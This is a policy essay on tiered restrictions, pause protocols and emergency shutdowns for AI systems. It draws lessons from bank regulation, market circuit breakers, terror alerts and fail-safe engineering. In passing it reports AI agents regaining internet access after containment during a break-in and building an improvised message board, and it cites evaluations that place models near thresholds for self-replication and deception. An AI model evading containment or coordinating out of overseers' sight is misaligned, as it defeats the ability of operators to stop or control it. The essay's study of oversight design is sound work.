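| Pause protocols | An employee suspects extreme and imminent danger, or a model crosses a set limit | Immediate halt to training | The board accepts a case that resuming is safe |

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wrote in response to the US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews each frontier model for 30 days before release, and to give it a narrow emergency power. When someone reports an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then order a temporary restriction, but would have to obtain independent validation and issue a written determination within 30 days.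 If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse automatically. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and companies could challenge the result in court.

One objection is that nobody can properly examine a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking a specific claim, such as a reported way around a safeguard, against results from its earlier review. He notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he would turn into the new agency's technical core, has already carried out more than 40 evaluations. Those evaluations show that it can test models, but not that it can do so in three days. The centre has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, and he acknowledges that it could not do these checks today.

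Critics also expect industry to capture such an agency, or politicians to misuse it. Rasser thinks the present arrangement is worse, because in June a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown. His safeguards include:

- fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders
- unclassified findings
- several competing outside evaluators
- funding from Congress instead of industry fees
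- a sunset clause that would make Congress reauthorise the agency

He tells companies worried about delay that the 30-day review would mostly run alongside tests they already do, and that they could plan for it. A sudden worldwide shutdown gives their customers no chance to plan.

The ladder would have given officials better choices in June, but its deadlines are long for an attack in progress. The main break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a 72-hour review might have ended only when the attack did. Developers would still need faster restrictions of their own. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the June suspension, which lasted 18 days. Only the early check and the milder steps could have improved on it. Two of those steps are hard to tell apart, since one involves "narrower access" and the next "controlled access".

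### Proving danger or proving safety

Rasser's restrictions end unless the government proves its case for keeping them, but under the pause protocols, work stays stopped unless the project's technical teams can show it is safe to continue.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff order an immediate halt to a training run. A designated senior colleague would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the pause to internal risk teams within an hour, and the board and a senior government official would hear of a credible threat within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that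 the risk is acceptable).

The main objection is that a spy or a disgruntled employee could stop the project at will. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk because a dangerous system might leave little time to ask permission. She thinks requiring senior approval for any stop longer than an hour would limit the damage. Toyota accepts a similar risk on its production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line over a safety or quality concern. A rule like this might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff saw warning signs but the test continued.

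A more awkward problem is that the protocol requires approval to prolong a pause and a safety case to end one, but doesn't make clear what happens by default if the managers can't agree on either. The board has the final say, but Hastings-Woodhouse believes nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a strict board might keep the project stopped for a very long time. She accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

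Whether a restriction should lapse or continue by default depends on who a mistake would harm. If a government cuts off a public AI service because of one company's complaint, thousands of customers suffer at once, so it makes sense for the order to lapse unless officials can justify it. Stopping an unfinished training run takes nothing away from existing users, so if the run might produce a system that nobody can control, it is reasonable to require proof of safety before it continues.

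### Grading harm and grading capability

China's guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of content rules. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), severity depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024) lists the draft's four levels as general, moderate, severe and particularly severe. Chinese emergency plans normally use level 1 for the most severe incidents, so immediate reporting at "level 3 and above" would cover all but the mildest.

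The guide divides the work into four phases. In the preparedness phase, providers write plans for each type and level of incident, form a response team and hold drills. The monitoring and early warning phase includes automatic alerts. In the response phase, providers assess the incident, activate the right plan, investigate, restore the service and test it. The last phase is review and improvement.

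Leaving the choice of restriction to the provider lets it match the response to the type of incident. A data leak and a flood of fake news reports might be equally severe, but throttling would be a poor answer to the leak. However, two companies might respond very differently to the same incident. The levels also depend largely on the harm done, so a dangerous near miss could be given a low level.

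The yellow and red lines are meant to work earlier. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed only basic testing for models below the yellow line. Assessors decide where a model belongs by considering what it can do, who or what might cause harm with it, and where people will use it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) applied the scheme to the frontier models of mid-2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, and most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The results are too old to show where today's models belong, but the persuasion result points to a lasting design problem. If most models are in the same zone, the zone no longer helps anyone decide which of them need attention.

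Leaving a zone also works differently when the threshold is a capability. The number of incidents may fall from one week to the next, but a model that can write a working cyberattack today will still be able to do so next month. It can return to green only if its safeguards improve or society gets better at withstanding the harm. Tse and colleagues allow for the second route, because their thresholds also depend on society's resilience.

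Tse and colleagues focus mainly on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't throttle it, disable a tool or restore an earlier version on other people's computers. It also can't rely on the safety training, which users can undo with a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models, and most of the restrictions have to come before release. They cite GLM-5.3, whose developer first had vetted security partners test it, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are published, the developer can't recall it.

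Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes it more likely. Even if they are right, releasing the weights makes a loss of control harder to contain. A staged regime can quickly restrict a service run by one operator, but a published model may have thousands of operators.

### Developers' own tiers

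Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most of these policies set separate thresholds for different dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, along with a procedure for serious safety incidents.

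Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. An alert means that a model might reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of tests. This is a good way to allow for the time between tests. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company only half marks for monitoring risk, because its policy tracks no indicators other than capabilities.

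Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. The policy director of METR, a research organisation that helped develop the first such policy, warned that abandoning clear thresholds might let risk rise gradually without anyone reacting. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes a current policy built around safety roadmaps, regular risk reports, executive approval and external review.

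Anthropic dropped the commitment, but nine months later it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

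These measures show that a developer can restrict itself before anything goes wrong. They are less useful as a model for tiers, because the company used its own judgement and outsiders could not have relied on it to act. The training delay may also postpone dangerous capabilities by less time than the delay itself lasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the median postponement would be two to three days. This may be partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

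Zhang and colleagues see frontier safety policies as tools for the prevention and monitoring phases of an emergency. These policies have better-developed rules for releasing a model than for taking permissions away from one already in use.

### Entering and leaving a tier

Each tier should have a restriction clearly different from those above and below it, so that an engineer woken at night would know what to change. AIGI (2025), an AI governance initiative at Oxford, recommends matching mitigations to each tier.

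The exit condition should also be in writing before anyone uses the tier. Whoever lifts a restriction will get the blame if something then goes wrong, while few people will blame the person who leaves it in place for another month.

Finally, the threshold for leaving a tier should be lower than the one for entering it. Thermostats work on this principle, which engineers call hysteresis. A heater might come on at 19 degrees and go off at 21, so that it doesn't switch on and off every few seconds around 20.

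Suppose, for example, that the logistics company drops its rule of four quiet weeks and sets its agent's permissions each week by the previous week's count of attempts to reach systems the agent doesn't need. Consider only the tier that begins at ten attempts. With one threshold, the restriction ends when the count falls below ten. With two, it ends when the count falls to five. For simplicity, suppose also that the restriction doesn't affect the count.

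| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 7 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Restricted, one threshold | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Restricted, two thresholds | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

With one threshold, the company changes the agent's permissions six times. The restriction is always a week behind, so the agent is unrestricted in all three weeks when the count reaches ten. With two thresholds, the company changes the permissions only twice, and the agent is restricted in two of those three weeks.

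The drawback is that the agent gets its permissions back in week 11 instead of week 8 and spends eight weeks under restriction instead of three. If the night shift needs 40 hours a week to do the agent's work, the five extra weeks take 200 hours. That may be acceptable for a logistics company, but a similar delay in lifting a full shutdown could do far more harm. The decision rule for thresholds also applies to lifting restrictions, so a restriction should end once the remaining danger no longer justifies it.

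The gap between the two thresholds should be wider than the indicator's ordinary weekly variation. But even a long run of low counts may mislead, because a restriction often affects the indicator. An agent that can't create accounts won't misuse new ones, even if it is still dangerous. To find out whether the agent is still dangerous, the company has to return some permissions and watch what happens, preferably with extra logging. An operator should therefore usually loosen restrictions one tier at a time, though it may need to jump several tiers when tightening them.

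### The American terror alerts

In March 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government introduced a five-tier colour scale for the risk of terrorism: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level started at yellow. Over the next nine years it moved between yellow and orange and never fell to blue or green. The government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

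The presidential directive that created the system told officials to rely on "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation" and to review the level regularly, but the level stayed the same if a review reached no decision. After the 2006 plot, the government raised the whole aviation sector to orange, and it stayed there until the system ended in 2011.

Officials may have been right that the risk was never low, in which case two of the five tiers were useless and yellow had become the normal state. Intelligence about terrorism is also much harder to count than an AI agent's attempts to open a forbidden system. But even if the danger had receded, officials would have had reason not to lower the level, since none wanted to announce a reduction shortly before an attack. The colours also told ordinary people little about what to do, because the advice at yellow and orange was largely to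 stay alert. A government task force reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst had lost confidence in it.

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with alerts about particular threats. An alert could be "elevated", for a credible threat, or "imminent", for one that was also specific and close at hand. It included a description of the threat, where possible, and advice on what people should do. Each alert expired on a set date unless the department extended it because new information justified doing so.

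This solved the problem of alerts that never came down, but the department set such a high threshold for issuing one that it had issued none by December 2015. It then added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general trends that didn't amount to a specific threat. Bulletins also had end dates, but for the next four years the department usually issued a new one about terrorism as the old one expired.

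## Automatic triggers or human decision: evidence from banks and stock markets

Premise 3 also requires those in charge to apply a restriction when it is due. The American terror alerts left every change of level to officials, who were slow to lower it. When a restriction costs money or upsets powerful people, officials are more often slow to impose it. An automatic trigger takes that choice away from them. US exchanges have had automatic trading halts since 1988, and American banking law has had partly automatic triggers since the early 1990s, so both have been tested in real crises.

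### Why officials wait

Suppose a supervisor thinks a bank is in trouble. If she closes it, shareholders lose their money, staff lose their jobs and local politicians complain, all within days. Some people will always believe the bank could have recovered. If she waits, the losses may grow, but they come later and fall on an insurance fund or on her successor.

Under the decision rule for thresholds, if a justified closure prevents five times as much harm as a needless one causes, closure is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 16.7%. Suppose the supervisor would take all the blame for a needless closure but has only a one in four chance of still being in her job when the harm from waiting occurs. To her, the benefit of a justified closure is only 1.25 times the harm of a needless one, so her personal threshold rises to 1/2.25, or about 44%. Between 17% and 44%, she will wait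 even if she is neither corrupt nor lazy, although the public would be better off if she acted.

American savings institutions, which specialised in home loans, showed the effect on a large scale in the 1980s. Rising interest rates had made many of them insolvent, but regulators relaxed the rules and let them keep operating. The owners had little left to lose, so some gambled with government-insured deposits. In April 1987, five US senators met regulators about their treatment of one such institution, Lincoln Savings and Loan. Examiners recommended a government takeover the next month, but it did not happen until April 1989. Lincoln's failure cost more than $3 billion, and the whole crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

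Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to restrict a bank as its finances worsen. The most thorough test of it is *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

There are two main arguments against automatic triggers. The first is that a rule can respond only to what its designers thought to measure, so it may misfire or do nothing in a case nobody foresaw. The second is that people who know the threshold will act before it is reached, sometimes in ways that make the emergency worse. Banks provide a good test of the first argument, and stock markets of the second.

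### How prompt corrective action works

The indicator is capital, roughly what would be left for a bank's owners if it sold everything and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million in assets and $94 million in debts has $6 million in capital, so it can lose $6 million and still repay everyone. The law, printed in govinfo's *Title 12*, divides banks into five categories by capital. The leverage ratio compares capital with the bank's assets, while the risk-based ratios give more weight to riskier assets. The table shows the main thresholds at the time of GAO's evaluation. Regulators have since tightened some of the other ratios.

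| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | None beyond ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | A recovery plan, generally within 45 days; limits on growth; prior approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business |
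| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | At least one stronger measure, such as a sale of shares, a merger or new management; no bonuses or pay rises for senior executives without approval |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Not used | A receiver or conservator, generally within 90 days |

A bank must pass every test to stay out of the lower categories. The rules also bar it from paying a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.

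In the last tier, control of the bank passes to a receiver or a conservator. A receiver takes over a failed bank, sells what it can and winds up the rest, while a conservator runs the bank to preserve it. The receiver is normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures the deposits.

Regulators keep some discretion at almost every tier. The recovery plan and the growth limits are compulsory, but for a significantly undercapitalised bank, the regulator must take certain measures, including a sale of shares or a merger, unless it determines that they wouldn't help. It may choose other measures from a long list.

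Even at the 90-day deadline, the regulator can try something other than a receiver or conservator if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why this would be better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised about nine months after it entered the category, a receiver must take over unless the bank meets strict conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. Officials can still delay, but they must keep justifying the delay in writing, and if they do nothing, the law requires the bank to close.

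### What happened in the financial crisis

Few banks failed in the years before 2007, so the financial crisis was the regime's first hard test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 had recovered. The other 46 were dissolved, mostly through mergers, at little or no cost to the insurance fund.

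All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the regime's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for another 25 banks that failed without ever entering the three lowest categories. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

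The triggers came too late to do much more. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. In 40% of the 270 cases, the bank was already significantly or critically undercapitalised when the first action under the regime came, too late for the mildest tier to help. By the time a bank's capital falls, its loans may have been going bad for a year or more.

Supervisors had often noticed the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median bank had been listed 631 days before it failed. But supervisors did not reliably act on what they noticed. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action outside the regime until their last 180 days, and 28% faced none until their last 90. These figures fell to 22% and 8% for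 later failures, so supervisors acted faster once the crisis was obvious.

The comparison of losses probably makes the regime look less useful than it was. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay well clear of the thresholds, so anticipation helped here. Banks that survived for this reason don't appear among the 569. Regulators also said that the 90-day deadline helped state officials close banks despite pressure to spare them, and gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. These claims are plausible and describe benefits that were lacking in the 1980s, but they come from people who run the system, and GAO put no figures on the benefits.

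The crisis also set off many triggers. The average number of banks in the three lowest categories each quarter rose from fewer than 10 to about 132. One industry group complained that the regime worsens downturns by forcing banks to protect their capital just when they need to use it.

GAO tested whether other indicators would have given more warning. Its statistical model added earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities, unstable funding and the concentration of lending in a few sectors. For early 2008, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without setting off a capital trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Most of the indicators came from 1990s research, so GAO had not simply picked them to fit this crisis. It recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, but warned that a threshold low enough to catch most troubled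 banks would also catch more healthy ones.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was classed as well capitalised, the top category, at the end of 2022, but it failed on 10 March 2023. Signature Bank, also well capitalised, failed two days later. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a higher ratio of top-quality capital than the average bank of its size. The capital triggers therefore did not take effect in either case, and the two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

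Silicon Valley Bank took large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost market value. Accounting rules allow a bank to leave such losses out of its capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the review by the central bank's inspector general, puts the unrecorded losses on those bonds at about $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 and $15.2 billion a year later. By the third quarter of 2022, the unrealised losses on all the bank's investments came to 110% of its capital.

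On 8 March 2023 the parent company announced that the bank had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, almost a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion for the day after. A regime that measures capital every quarter and allows 90 days for a takeover is too slow to respond usefully to such a run.

Human supervisors did little better, even with much more time. In February 2021 they told the bank's managers that they were pursuing an enforcement action over its computer systems, but later decided just to monitor progress. That autumn, examiners found basic weaknesses in the bank's plans for a cash shortage and proposed a lower rating. Officials put off the ratings for six months to collect more evidence, partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only four months earlier. Supervisors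 downgraded the bank in August 2022 and planned an informal agreement that would commit its board to fixing the problems. They still hadn't issued it when the bank failed, and had scheduled a review of the bank's exposure to interest rates for May 2023.

In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that supervisors did not do enough about the weaknesses they found. It also blamed a 2018 law and later rule changes that loosened oversight of banks of this size. Fortune (2023) reported that the changes made supervisors justify action more fully, which in some cases slowed them down and made them reluctant to escalate. So rules about evidence, as well as timid officials, may cause delay.

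GAO concluded that Congress should consider compulsory triggers based on something other than capital. Congress had already asked for something similar in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told the Federal Reserve to write rules for earlier intervention at large financial companies, using several forward-looking measures. But officials can delay writing a trigger as well as using one. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finalised it, and GAO later found that important parts of what Congress had asked for were still missing.

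The regulators' objections to new triggers are stronger than that history suggests. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that exact criteria would leave examiners little room to deal with new risks. FDIC officials said that the warning signs from past crises might not matter in the next one. Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly supports these objections. GAO's 2011 model treated a large holding of securities as a sign of safety, because a bank can sell them quickly to raise cash, but securities were the main source of Silicon Valley Bank's losses. Examiners made a similar mistake in August 2022, when they were reassured that 64% of the bank's assets were in cash and bonds.

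A trigger based on unresolved warnings might have worked better, because its designers wouldn't need to predict the cause of the next failure. No rule specified how many open supervisory concerns were too many. Silicon Valley Bank had 17 at the end of 2019, and officials told GAO that it had roughly three times as many as the average bank in its group.

### Trading halts in New York and Shanghai

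A market circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move too far in a day. The pause is meant to give people time to find out what is happening and to let buyers come forward. The New York exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 23% in one day. China introduced its own in January 2016.

| | United States, since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
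|---|---|---|
| Index | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
| 15-minute halt | Fall of 7%, and again at 13% | Rise or fall of 5% |
| Halt for the rest of the day | Fall of 20% | Rise or fall of 7% |
| Distance from first halt to closure | 13 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

The American system halted trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, each time because the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. The index did not fall 13% on any of those days, so it did not trigger the stronger halts. Nobody had to decide whether a 7% fall was serious enough to stop trading, and traders knew when the market would reopen.

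China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On 4 January 2016, its first day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. About six minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and after the pause the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. That evening the securities regulator suspended the system, saying it had done more harm than good.

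### The magnet effect

The Chinese regulator blamed the magnet effect, in which trading speeds up as a halt approaches and makes the halt more likely. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) explains how this could happen. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by tomorrow. It would normally sell its shares gradually, because a large sale pushes the price down. But if the market is close to a halt, the fund may not be able to sell later, so it sells now. When many funds do this, their sales push the price towards the level that triggers the halt. In a version of the model with two markets, traders move to the second when the first is close to a halt.

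Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which investors disagree about future profits and the optimists borrow money to buy shares from the pessimists. While the market is open, optimists can limit their risk from a falling price by selling some shares. They cannot do this during a halt, so they must reduce their borrowing before it begins. The pessimists must then hold more of the shares, which they will do only at a lower price. Everyone can foresee this, so the price becomes lower and more volatile even before it nears the threshold.

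A price close to any threshold is more likely to reach it soon, whether or not reaching it triggers anything. Chen and colleagues therefore compare their model market with an otherwise identical one without a circuit breaker, and find that the breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. Real markets have no identical counterpart for comparison, so the magnet effect is much harder to prove outside a model.

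China is the best-known example of a magnet effect, but other explanations for the market's falls are possible. The currency was falling, new manufacturing figures were weak, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. The CSI 300 also fell about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January, after the breaker had been removed. The rapid fall to the 7% threshold after each reopening does look like a magnet effect, but the earlier falls may have had little to do with the breaker.

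Studies disagree on whether limits on single shares have a magnet effect. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where prices could move only a fixed percentage in a day. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one, which matters in a crash. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange. There, a share that reached its limit went into a short auction and then resumed normal trading, so traders had little reason to rush to trade before the limit was reached.

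A working group of American exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the trading halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm, and found no significant magnet effect. The group was assessing its members' own system, and three of the four halts came within about six minutes of the opening, which left little time for prices to accelerate towards the threshold. But on 16 March the S&P 500 was at one point down about 12%, within a percentage point of the next halt, without triggering it.

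The evidence suggests that the effect is larger when people expect to lose more at the threshold. A trader loses little in a 15-minute pause but can lose a lot if the market closes until the next day. China set the threshold for closure two percentage points beyond the threshold for a pause, so everyone who returned from the pause had reason to sell immediately.

A staged regime for AI could create the same kind of rush. A department that expects to lose its agent after ten incidents may hurry through its riskiest work after the ninth. A developer that expects a compulsory pause may start its largest training run early. The remedy is to make the automatic tier mild and brief, and to leave a wide gap before the next one. Customers who lose access to one company's model can also switch to another's, much as traders can move to the second market in Subrahmanyam's analysis. American circuit breakers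 halt trading on all the country's stock exchanges at once, but a company that restricts its own model can't restrict its competitors' models.

### Mixed triggers

The evidence from banks and stock markets doesn't support leaving the whole decision to either a rule or officials. The rule for banks relied on a lagging indicator, while supervisors had better information but often didn't use it. A mixed trigger leaves some decisions to a rule and others to officials. In the American stock market, for example, short halts are automatic, but the Securities and Exchange Commission decides whether to impose a longer suspension. It can stop all trading for up to 90 days if the president does not disapprove.

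For an AI system, software could impose a small restriction, such as throttling the system or cutting its internet access for a few hours, as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold. A named person would then decide whether to lift the restriction, keep it or move to a higher tier. This would automate the first step of the earlier advice, which was to throttle on a first alarm and use the time gained to decide about a shutdown.

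An automatic trigger makes people decide whether to resume, but they can still decide badly. An automatic pause would have stopped OpenAI's hacking test when the alarm was raised on 27 June, and someone would have had to give a reason for restarting it. That might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents got back onto the internet even after staff rebuilt the affected service in early July.

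Another mixed design automatically requires officials to consider acting and to justify inaction to their superiors. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement whenever a serious concern was repeated or remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Examiners who preferred not to escalate had to explain why in writing to regional managers. FDIC examiners had first raised concerns about Signature Bank's access to cash in 2018, and these were still unresolved when the bank failed in 2023. According to GAO, the new rule would have required examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019. The FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before the bank failed. GAO points out that examiners can consider enforcement and still not act, and the FDIC has said it will make escalation the expected response.

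An AI developer could easily copy this rule. If OpenAI had referred any behaviour that stayed unexplained for two weeks to a senior manager, the manager would have learned of the agents' improvised message board by 9 June, about a month before the break-in. The rule would work even for behaviour that nobody had thought to measure. Managers would also receive many reports of harmless oddities, so the company would have to limit the rule to behaviour that crosses a security boundary or is equally serious.

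The comparison with banks is strongest on the reasons for delay. A developer that restricts its own model loses revenue at once, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. An engineer who stops an important test over a false alarm risks blame, much as a bank supervisor does. Fixed triggers can protect both from that blame, as they protected state officials who had to close local banks.

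The comparison with banks is much weaker on measurement. Banks report capital under common rules, and GAO could test its indicators on hundreds of failures. AI developers have no common unit of danger and only a handful of serious incidents to learn from, so any threshold they choose will be partly a guess, which is a poor basis for an automatic shutdown. AI agents can also do harm in minutes, so an AI operator may have only an hour to make a decision that takes a bank supervisor a week.

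Banking also has an agency that can take over a failed firm and keep serving its customers. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and appointed the FDIC as receiver, and by Monday customers could get all their money through a temporary bank run by the FDIC. The FDIC could do this because it had the legal power, trained staff and long practice. No agency has the engineers, computing power or authority to take over a frontier developer's models and keep them running for users, so if a trigger removed the developer from control, nobody could take its place.

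## Safe states: what it means for a machine or an institution to fail safely

Premise 4 is that the restricted state is safer than the unrestricted one. This held when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, because another institution got customers' accounts working again within days. It fails when nothing can take over the work or when stopping suddenly is itself dangerous. Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they have separate names for solutions that people often confuse.

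### Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-operational

A fail-safe design reaches the safe state without anyone having to act. The classic example is the train air brake, in which compressed air in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released. If the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and air stored on each wagon applies the brakes.

A fail-secure device stays locked when it fails. A fail-secure electric lock on a medicine store keeps the door shut during a power cut, which protects the medicine. The same lock on a fire exit could trap people inside, so electric locks on exits usually release when the power fails.

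A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. Some airliners, for example, can land themselves in thick fog. Just before touchdown, the pilots may not see the runway, so switching off the automatic landing system could be more dangerous than letting it finish. These aircraft therefore carry enough duplicate equipment to complete the landing after any single failure.

Redundancy means having more parts than a task requires. A modern car has two hydraulic brake circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. Engineers use redundancy to make systems fail-operational, but it doesn't determine what happens if every copy fails.

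One organisation may need several of these designs. If a bank's AI agent breaks down, its unapproved payments should stay blocked, while customers should still be able to see their balances.

The same choice arises when the monitor breaks down instead of the system it watches. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a software layer that checks a robot's actions against safety rules. If the layer crashes, the robot can carry on unmonitored, which engineers call failing open, or stop, which they call failing closed. This design fails closed, although the paper acknowledges that stopping could cause failures in time-critical work. In the paper's evaluation, the layer also missed 38.7% of rule violations overall and detected people nearby only 24.8% of the time. Failing closed does not help with these misses, because the layer is still running when they happen.

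### Escalators, process plants and railways

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez distinguishes four paradigms of stopping. The simplest is the escalator, where stopping is nearly always safe and anyone may press the red button.

An emergency stop button helps only if someone presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. But publicity can also encourage needless stops, which can injure riders. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its buttons for fear of pranks.

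A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release that the shutdown is meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Automatic sensors and valves can do this for them if a measurement crosses its threshold. In a common fail-safe arrangement, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards its safe state. Relief valves and physical barriers add protection if the automatic system fails.

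However, the shutdown system can become a target. In 2017, investigators found malware that could reprogram the safe-shutdown controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A staged regime for AI would create similar targets, since an attacker could disable the shutdown mechanism or use it to cause an outage.

Stopping a train can endanger the one behind it, because the stopped train may be in its path. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 therefore required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who heard one explode had to stop. If he then saw no further signal, he had to assume danger.

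The nearest place to stop may also be a bad one. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or at the next platform. Passengers need to know that the driver is responding. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm but saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About 13 climbed out onto the track.

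A train can also stop without being safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. This was the right response to the fire, but it cut off the air supply to the brakes. The air leaked away, too slowly to set off the automatic brakes on the wagons, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Regulators responded with new rules on how crews must secure a stopped train.

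### When a fleet of robotaxis stopped

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were, a few of them in the middle of intersections, and that other drivers had to swerve around them. Stopping may be a reasonable safe state for one car on a quiet street, but many cars stopping at once across a city can block ambulances and fire engines.

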